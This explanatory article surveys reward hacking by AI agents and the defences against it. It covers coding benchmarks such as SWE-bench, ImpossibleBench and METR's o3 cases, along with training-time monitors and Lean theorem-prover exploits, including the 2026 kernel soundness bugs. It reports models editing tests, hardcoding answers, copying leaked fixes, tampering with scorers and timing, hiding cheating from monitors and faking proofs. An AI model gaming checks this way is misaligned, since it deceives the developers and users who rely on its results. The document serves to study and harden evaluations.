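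Tests can also be faulty, which gives agents another reason to cheat. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, with most of the tests in a file that the agents could read and edit. In nine of the problems, the tests contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several correct answers. The three agents together stored test answers in their code in nine of 27 attempts on the nine faulty problems, compared with four of 435 attempts on the other 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that developers could prevent some cheating by correcting their tests.

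### Tests and scores that the agent can change

SWE-bench's harness runs the tests in the same isolated copy of the project that contains the agent's patch. It first restores the official test files but leaves other files the agent added. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a nine-line file is enough to make the harness record nearly every task as solved.

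METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, has seen models do similar things without being told to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. In one, the task was to write fast code. o3 submitted a program that found the correct result in the scorer's memory and interfered with the timing, so that it seemed to run almost instantly. In another, o3 changed the comparison so that any output counted as correct.

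How often models reward hacked depended heavily on the task. An early version of o3 did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's suites of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it reward hacked in every run. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also be harder. The model also seemed able to recognise some of its exploits as unwanted. When METR asked whether one such plan was in line with the user's intention, it answered no all ten times, but on some other tasks it reliably answered yes.

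It can be hard to tell a cheat from an honest but poor solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using tests that contradict the task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The agent is instructed to follow the written specification and to stop and explain if a test conflicts with it, so any pass breaks the instructions.

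They made 349 such tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks when one test had the wrong expected result, and 54% when a new test directly contradicted an existing one. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, despite an instruction not to. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a particular test and code that returned different outputs for the same input on successive calls.

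These rates come from tasks the agents could not solve honestly, so they are not estimates of how often the same agents cheat on tasks they could solve.

### Answers left within reach

The bugs in SWE-bench come from public projects, so their fixes are public too. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026), Jain, who works at Cursor, the maker of a widely used coding tool, reported on how often agents use these public fixes. A language model audited 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor could see everything the agent had done, but not whether the run had passed.

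By the auditor's count, 63% of the successful runs retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Opus found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of all runs, and found it in the project history included with the task in another 9%.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access, and Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, and recommends tests based on private code, such as its own CursorBench. But Composer's score had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

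If the 63% figure is accurate, about 55% of all runs passed with a retrieved fix (0.63 × 87.1%), yet the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor blocked the sources. Opus could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. The drop may overstate Opus's dependence on leaked fixes, because the block also cut off online documentation that a programmer could fairly consult. Jain adds that the results depend on the prompt, and that Cursor's copies of the tasks were made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the future history.

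Leaked fixes can still distort comparisons between models. The table gives results on SWE-bench Multilingual, with each Claude and GPT model at the highest effort setting that Cursor tested.

| Model | Standard harness | Restricted harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
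| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points on the standard harness but by only six on the restricted one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappears when the models can't look up the answers.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Developers can easily add an instruction not to cheat. METR tried four such instructions on one task, running o3 20 times with each and counting how often its first response included a plan to reward hack. Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

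| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%, so the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping o3 on this task.

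Zhong and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt could greatly change how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, they told the agent in the loosest prompt to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and in the strictest to stop and explain any test that conflicted with the specification. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%. The benefit was much smaller on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one.

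Letting agents end the task by requesting human help reduced cheating on the impossible tasks. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent told not to cheat on an impossible task has nothing useful to submit, and the option to request help gives it an acceptable way to finish. METR's task had an honest solution, so the option might have helped less there.

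### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence is mixed on whether newer or more capable models cheat more. Cursor's results suggest that newer Claude models retrieve answers more often than older ones, but its GPT results show no such increase. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on one of METR's suites than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness.

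In SpecBench, by contrast, weaker models had larger gaps, but much of that gap comes from ordinary mistakes, which stronger models make less often. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all developers, and a downward one among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that their problems stayed the same while the models improved, so models may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

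*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested that possibility directly, with tasks such as cleaning data, tracing faults through logs and speeding up code. Every task has an honest solution but also allows shortcuts. In one task, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. The model o3 found an index that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. Thaman counts this as an exploit even though the submitted answers were right.

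The exploit rate ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. Thaman then made the honest solutions harder, with more data and tighter limits, and left the shortcuts unchanged. The exploit rate rose for every model.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
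| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The small rates are imprecise because each model had only about 275 scored attempts, so 0.6% represents one or two exploits. But the large differences are clear, and capability doesn't explain them. Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, yet Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut on the standard versions, while o3 did in about one in eight attempts.

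Training is a more likely explanation. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained V3 mostly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times V3's. Within OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models whose training relied more heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher rates. Thaman acknowledges that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two DeepSeek models differ in their whole post-training process, and capability or data could explain some of the differences at the other companies.

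On ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks, agents cheated more when the original task was easy, which seems to conflict with Thaman's result. The two findings are compatible if cheating depends on both need and ability. Making an honest solution harder increases the need to cheat. When an honest pass is impossible, every agent has the same need, and an agent that understands the code more easily is better able to find a shortcut. A more capable model has less need to cheat on a given task but more ability to do it, so greater capability can either increase or decrease cheating.

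A low exploit rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones. Many of these studies also tested models from 2025, which are far less capable than today's best. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests models more broadly, in eight settings that include tasks other than coding. It reports that every frontier model tested exploited loopholes, and that xAI's Grok 4 did so most often.

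### When exploits earn rewards in training

An exploit that inflates a benchmark score can spread when it occurs in training, because there it also earns a reward. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which agents recovered leaked code in 12% of their attempts at one set of tasks, and those attempts made up 43% of the ones that earned a reward. Training therefore reinforced recovering leaked code far more than its overall frequency would suggest, until the developers removed the leaks they had found. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same tendency in an experiment with a Qwen model whose training environments still contained the future fixes.

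*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares training with and without a block on looking up the original projects online. Alibaba's Qwen team had already removed future changes from the projects' histories, along with the links to the online originals. Later in training, the agents learned to restore those links or download the projects again. The team couldn't practically cut off the internet entirely, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, the team added a rule that rejects commands that appear to fetch the original project and tells the agent why.

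The report plots SWE-bench Verified scores during training with and without the blocker. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve the fixes more often as it became more capable, so its score no longer measured coding ability alone. With the blocker, the average run grew from 50 turns to 130 during training, which the team interprets as a new ability to handle long tasks. After reading a sample of runs, the team concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated reward hacking.

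*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), by the same team, examines another model, Qwen-Turbo, in environments that the team had already hardened. Overall, 60% of its training runs passed the tests. Runs that tampered with the scoring software passed only 41% of the time, so tampering no longer seemed to help. But runs that retrieved a finished solution passed 72% of the time. Only 4% of runs did this, but training would tend to make it more common. These are correlations, and agents may have been more likely to tamper when they were already stuck.

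The team then added a monitor that checked each run's commands, file access and network use for known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. During training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
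| Passed, with a shortcut that the monitor flags | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with no flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. Its total score was almost eight points higher, but its rate of unflagged passes was 20 points lower. That rate had dropped sharply late in training, which resembles the earlier example of a trick spreading through a policy.

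The result is impressive, but the same monitor both shaped the training and measured the result. If the model learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise, they would count as clean passes. Testing both models in a sealed environment like Cursor's would give a more independent measurement.

Learning to reward hack can also lead models to misbehave beyond the tasks they were trained on. In November 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to Rogero, these models became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested such a model only in conversation could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

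Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still use exploits, but because its instructions allow them, training doesn't reinforce disobedience as well. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later work has found that the protection is incomplete. Anthropic recommends it only as one of several measures. Even with inoculation prompting, a model that earns rewards through exploits isn't learning to do the task.

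The misbehaviour also occurs outside benchmarks and experiments. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found that nearly 2% contained severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening oversight. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

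### Repairs and their limits

A repair that works against one kind of failure may do nothing against another.

| Repair | Tests cover too little | Agent can alter the tests or score | Answers are within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Helps if they check different behaviour | Helps only if the agent's code can't interfere with them | No: a copied fix passes |
| Protected scoring | No | Yes | Helps only if it also hides the answers |
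| No project history or open internet | No | No | Yes, for the sources it removes |
| Review of the agent's actions | Sometimes | Often | Often |

Thaman found that fairly simple changes to the test harness, such as protecting the scoring files and limiting what the agent could read, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Newer benchmarks build in such protections from the start. The harness for *Multi-step SWE* (2026) treats the agent's code as potentially hostile. It rebuilds the program from source, blocks the agent's code from accessing the score and the expected outputs, and gives zero if the tests fail to run. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is a replacement benchmark that its developers call harder to game.

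In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, since agents use test results to correct honest mistakes. Read-only access to the tests restored the ordinary scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised a particular test.

**Held-out tests.** Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of the tests for each problem, up to a maximum of ten. On the well-posed problems, no program with stored answers passed all the held-out tests. But three of Claude Code's programs passed every test using rules of thumb that would fail on other inputs, and a few legitimate programs failed a single held-out test. Held-out tests are therefore an easy first filter. They also have to stay hidden, because a developer who keeps choosing the version of an agent that does best on them is in effect selecting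 for those tests too.

**Automated reviewers.** In the same study, language models that read the finished code did better than the held-out tests. Two of the seven judges made no errors on the well-posed problems, though the full set of problems included only 12 confirmed cases of cheating or rule-of-thumb solutions. Larger projects are harder to review. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent justified matching a faulty test as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this. Reading a model's reasoning helps, but for 28% of the exploits in Thaman's study, the reasoning contained no explicit justification.

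Using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal is riskier than using them to find problems. METR warns that penalising the exploits a monitor catches also rewards the ones it misses, and cites experiments in which models learned to hide their cheating. METR would prefer that developers use monitors to find flaws in the scoring and then correct them. The Qwen team's method combines the two approaches by penalising known shortcuts while searching for new ones. It also checks the agent's actions, which may be harder to disguise than its reasoning because an agent has to fetch a fix to copy it. That advantage would not apply to an exploit written into the submitted code.

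**Automated audits.** Developers can attack their own graders before other agents have a chance to cheat. Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack, an agent that studies how a benchmark scores submissions, searches for eight common kinds of flaw, and writes an exploit to test whether the flaws matter. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. BenchJack looks for weaknesses in graders, much as AlphaStar's exploiters looked for weaknesses in other players. Its scores show what an agent can do when it sets out to cheat and can study the grader in advance, so they don't indicate how often other agents cheat.

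Wang, Li and colleagues also alternated these attacks with repairs. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to less than 10%. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, it fell to zero within three rounds. But as with KataGo's defences, a benchmark that BenchJack can no longer exploit may still be vulnerable to a different or more capable attacker.

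The Qwen team also uses an agent to remove training tasks whose instructions are unclear or whose tests don't match the instructions. Faulty tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved, so a task that looks very difficult may just be broken. Training on the filtered set improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. The filter makes mistakes, and it is considerably less accurate at judging whether tests match a task than whether the instructions are clear.

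*The Verification Horizon* concludes from experience with these methods that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a model's abilities grow, so developers have to keep improving the grader along with the model. It also calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained training on an imperfect score. But the theorem it cites for this, by Skalse and colleagues, does not show that training will find an exploit, and Zhang's leaky test suite did little measurable harm.

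Qwen's developers removed the future fixes, blocked attempts to download them and then had to add a monitor that they kept updating. Each repair worked against the shortcuts the team knew about at the time. The grader can keep pace only if someone finds the new exploits, which gets harder as agents write more code than people can read. When a developer can state a program's requirements exactly, a machine-checked proof can cover every input instead of a sample, but most bug reports don't come with requirements that precise.

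## Mathematics: proof checkers and the statements they check

Mathematicians can often use the formal language of a proof assistant to state exactly what they want proved, and the program can then check the proof. AI developers mostly use a proof assistant called Lean. It is a much better grader than the test suites that coding agents have cheated, but language models have still earned credit for invalid Lean proofs and for valid proofs of the wrong statement.

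### Proving theorems as a game

A proof in Lean starts with a goal, which is the statement to prove together with the assumptions it allows. The user writes commands called tactics, and each one either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more new ones. Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every natural number n. An induction tactic replaces it with two goals, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1. The first follows by calculation. The second holds because (n + 1)² + (n + 1) equals (n² + n) + 2(n + 1), a sum of two even numbers. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

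Proving a theorem in Lean has most of the parts of a game like chess. The open goals are the position, the tactics are the moves, and Lean computes the result of each move and checks whether the player has won. DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's training loop to this game. A neural network suggests tactics, a tree search tries them in Lean, and the proofs it finds become training data for the network. The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*, an interview with Leonardo de Moura, describes Lean as the scaffolding for a "game" that AI could play in AlphaProof's silver-medal performance at the 2024 Olympiad.

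Theorem proving has no opponent, so someone has to supply statements of suitable difficulty. For AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to translate a large collection of problems from ordinary language into Lean. A failed proof attempt is also less informative than a lost game of Go, because the statement might be false or just too hard. AlphaProof therefore tries to disprove statements as well as prove them.

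Mistranslations do little harm in this kind of training. A mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, and Lean can check a proof of it, so the network learns real mathematics. At the Olympiad, where a proof of the wrong statement would not have counted, people translated the problems by hand.

### Four places where things can go wrong

In Lean, a large body of software, including the tactics, turns the user's text into a proof term, which spells out the whole argument in a form that a machine can check. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the term against the statement. The kernel should reject any bad term that a faulty tactic produces, so users can use tactics without having to trust them. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists this small trusted kernel among the system's main features.

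AI developers add a harness to turn Lean's response into a pass or a fail. Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to write the formal statement.

| Layer | Its job | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | To express the problem in Lean | It means something other than what people intended |
| Software around the kernel | To turn the file into a proof term | The proof never reaches the kernel, or depends on a wrong result from compiled code |
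| Kernel | To check the proof term | It accepts an invalid term |
| Harness | To decide whether a submission counts | It accepts a file that changes the problem or assumes the answer |

The first kind of failure can come from a single missing condition. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists an example from FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. The original problem defines a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. So a₁ = 2, a₂ = 4 − 2 = 2 and a₃ = 8 − 2 = 6. The task is to prove that n always divides aₙ.

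The Lean version makes the same assumption for every natural number n, and Lean's natural numbers include 0. Lean's mathematical library gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the sum for n = 0 is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. The assumption therefore implies that 0 = 1, so no sequence satisfies it. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a few lines are enough to prove either that n divides aₙ or that it doesn't, and the kernel would be right to accept both proofs.

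### Proofs that the kernel never checked

Lean lets users leave gaps in a proof with the placeholder `sorry` and normally warns about them. Before version 4.20.0, one tactic, which searches the library for a useful next step, could leave a gap without a warning. If a certain other error also occurred, Lean stopped before passing the theorem to the kernel but reported no problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek's theorem-proving model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, that relied on this bug, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, which draws on a university mathematics competition.

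Vamshi and Yang (2026) show in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* how much the bug could distort a score. They ran the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 659 PutnamBench problems, both with independent attempts and with a tree search that used Lean's verdicts as part of its reward. They then had Lean list the axioms behind every proof that compiled. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If a proof has a hidden gap, its theorem depends on a special axiom that stands for the gap.

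| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

In the last row, 43% of the apparent solutions were false. Quadrupling the number of independent attempts added five apparent solutions but only one real one. The search didn't clearly raise the share of false solutions, which ranged from 31% to 44% without it and from 41% to 43% with it, and it found many more real proofs. Each row comes from a single run.

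Such cases show that provers trained by reinforcement learning can exploit loopholes that raise their reward, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues go too far in concluding that these provers will exploit any such loophole. Vamshi and Yang tested two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, with the same version of Lean and found no false proofs from either. Both were also trained partly by reinforcement learning, but they may never have come across this bug, in which case training could not have reinforced its use.

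Some Lean proofs also bypass the kernel by running a compiled program to do a calculation and accepting its result, which is faster than having the kernel repeat every step. Such a proof relies on Lean's whole compiler being correct, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs have produced proofs of false statements. They recommend that harnesses forbid or restrict these proofs.

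Faults in low-level code can make even the display in Lean's editor misleading. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof of the theorem with the blue check marks that normally mean success. The proof exploits an error in a function that extracts parts of text strings. The security company found the error while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. The kernel's logic was not at fault. According to the Lean Language Reference, the check marks are sufficient for everyday work, which is reasonable advice for people checking their own proofs. But the marks depend on the definitions, notation and axioms in the file and its imports, so they offer much less protection against an author who wants to mislead.

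### A prover that rewrote its surroundings

The Chinese company Meituan trained a 560-billion-parameter model to prove theorems. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reports that the share of training problems that passed jumped suddenly around step 80. The team found that the model was cheating by exploiting weaknesses in the harness, though the jump looked like rapid learning.

The harness checked that the file compiled and that the definition of the target theorem was unchanged. The model could still edit everything around the theorem, including the imports, commands and supporting definitions. Long proofs need supporting results, so this freedom was useful. But a Lean statement's meaning depends on the surrounding material, which the model learned to change so that fake proofs would pass.

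The team wrote a parser that searches the whole file for such changes, then resumed training from step 80 with the new check in the reward. The table compares a model that kept training on the old reward until step 100 with one that trained on the new reward until step 96. Both models attempted the same 1,024 training problems. Each row adds a check to those above it.

| Check | Old reward | New reward |
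|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The parser finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The cheating model scored almost perfectly under the old checks and led by 29 points, but it trailed by 21 points under the new check. About 71% of the proofs that the old harness accepted from it were fake.

The repair made a large difference in only 16 steps, but the parser still rejected 29% of the retrained model's proofs that had passed the other checks. Further training may or may not have removed these. Any tricks that the parser misses would count as successes, as with the Qwen team's monitor for coding agents.

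### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

A soundness bug in the kernel is more serious than these because it can let someone prove False, Lean's name for a statement with no valid proof. They could then prove any other statement, since every statement follows from False. Lean's developers fixed several such bugs between July and September 2026, and AI models had helped people find at least five of them.

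Patrick Hulin found the first of the five bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker needed a metaprogram, a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file, running in the same process as the kernel. The notice *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* in the Lean Language Reference points out that such a program already had simpler ways of getting bad proofs accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, Lean's tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors. Lean released the fix on 22 July, but it is unclear how long the fix took because the notice does not say when Hulin reported the bug.

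The second bug did get past comparator. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance, that had no gaps and that the kernel accepted. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. De Moura wrote in his postmortem of 1 August, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that the first version of the fix came one hour after the report. A new release, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, came out the same day as the report.

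The fault was in how the kernel handled nested types. Lean users define a type of object by listing rules for building one. In a nested type, an object can contain a structure filled with more objects of the same type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel processes such a definition by generating a simpler auxiliary one. Parameters that none of the rules used disappeared from the auxiliary version, and the kernel never checked them. An invalid expression used as one of these parameters could then lead to a proof of False. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary files, would have caught the invalid expression, so the attack needed a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel.

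The false disproof also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust. Nanoda did check the position that the official kernel had missed, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The disproof placed an expression that this version wrongly accepted in the position that the official kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before the report about Lean. According to the postmortem, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

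Lean's developers then searched the kernel for related problems. *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists fixes for three more soundness bugs and one possible one. Only one of the four affected users of comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another three bugs found with the company's internal models, and *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* fixed them.

| Fault | Fix released | Other kernels |
|---|---|---|
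| Unchecked parameters in nested types (the Collatz bug) | 28 July | The latest nanoda caught it, but an older one did not |
| Equality checks that depended on the order of earlier checks | 21 August | Nanoda caught it |
| A faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Nanoda accepted the bogus proof |
| A memory counter that could overflow | 21 August | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |

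The equality bug shows how a reasonable shortcut can break a proof checker. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never reports unequal expressions as equal, but it can miss equal ones, so it might confirm that A equals B and B equals C without confirming that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored successful results in groups, so after the first two checks it would also treat A and C as equal. This was mathematically correct, but it meant that the kernel gave different results for the same comparison at different times, and a carefully built input could use that inconsistency to prove False.

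All three of Selsam's bugs required deliberately constructed input. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* therefore treats them as a risk for people who check untrusted proofs, not for those who only check their own. Training a model by reinforcement learning means checking millions of its proofs and strongly rewarding shortcuts that pass the checker, so developers should treat their own models' proofs as untrusted. Isabelle, one of Lean's main alternatives, has also had soundness bugs, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case.

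### How to check an untrusted proof

The simplest defence is to list the axioms a theorem depends on. This exposes hidden gaps, extra assumptions and reliance on compiled code, and it would have stopped DeepSeek's model from getting credit for the false proofs that Vamshi and Yang found. But Lean produces the list, so a metaprogram that has tampered with Lean could fake it, and a kernel bug might not show up in it.

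Comparator avoids tampering by separating the untrusted file from the check. The user first writes the statement in a trusted challenge file. According to the Lean Language Reference, comparator then processes the submitted file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach, and exports the finished proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it runs the kernel on the exported proof and compares the proved statement with the one in the challenge file. It also allows only a conservative set of axioms.

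This should stop most of the tricks described so far. A model that changes the definitions around a theorem, as LongCat-Flash-Prover did, ends up proving a statement that does not match the challenge file. Comparator probably also addresses the bug that helped DeepSeek's model, because a theorem that never reached the kernel has no finished proof to export, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does not. But according to its description, comparator used only the official kernel, so it could not catch the Collatz bug.

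Independent kernels cover that case. Lean runs a public site, the Kernel Arena, where anyone can submit a kernel, because disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. The protection this gives depends on how independent the kernels are. Lean4Lean, for instance, is a checker written in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that the checker can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes only 20–50% longer than the official kernel. But it is a direct adaptation of the official kernel. It probably shares some of the same bugs, according to Lean's page on the checker, and it did share the Collatz bug. Like the copy a Go program plays against in training, a copied checker can't expose a mistake it shares with the original.

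De Moura argues that the Collatz case still supports independent checking, since the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. That is fair, but the proof got past both programs, which also shows that an attacker can combine bugs on purpose. A kernel with a proof of its own correctness would be the more lasting solution. Mario Carneiro and others are working towards such a kernel in the Lean4Lean project, and nested types are among the last parts left to formalise.

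Max and Thomas, who both have experience with formal methods, have bet $256 on whether these defences will hold. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), Max bets that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds the flaw. Max argues that reinforcement learning reliably produces models that cheat, and that security research gives little reason to expect anyone to find every bug first. Max adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its Lean bugs by looking for them or found some because a model was exploiting them in training.

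Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating but doubts that a cheat would stay hidden for long. Once comparator exports a proof, the suspect file is only data, and experts can examine it in many ways without running the attacker's code. For example, the invalid definition in the Collatz disproof produced an error as soon as someone wrote it out as ordinary Lean source.

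Thomas's argument is more convincing for a famous conjecture than for training. Experts will examine a surprising disproof closely, but nobody reads the millions of proofs that earn rewards. Mathematicians can also recheck a published proof after the kernel is corrected, but by then a false proof in training has already changed the model.

### Statements that don't mean what they should

No kernel can check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for mismatches in five widely used benchmarks. They ran automated checks on 13 versions of these benchmarks, which contained 10,318 problems, including many duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate of an error, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of the certified cases were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. A model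 can cite an axiom declared in a problem file without proving it.

Most of the warnings concerned arithmetic. Every calculation in Lean has a result, even where ordinary mathematics gives none, so 2/0 is 0. For natural numbers, which can't be negative, 2 − 3 is 0. These conventions are convenient, but they can change the meaning of a statement that looks right. One FormalMath problem involves the numbers b² − 4b + 5 for positive whole b. The formal version uses only natural numbers, so Lean replaces b² − 4b with 0 whenever it should be negative.

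| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Value in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

The task is to show that this set contains every number of the form a² + 1, where a is a positive whole number (2, 5, 10, 17 and so on). The intended set does, but the Lean version is missing 2, so the formal statement is false and has no valid proof.

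Mistakes like this lower a prover's score, while others raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified defects. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. But provers scored lower on a corrected version of the ProofNet benchmark, some of whose original statements had been too weak. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

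A weak statement can also make a solved benchmark problem look like a discovery. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a formal version of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A strong prover is therefore good at exposing faulty statements, provided someone asks why a hard problem turned out to be easy.

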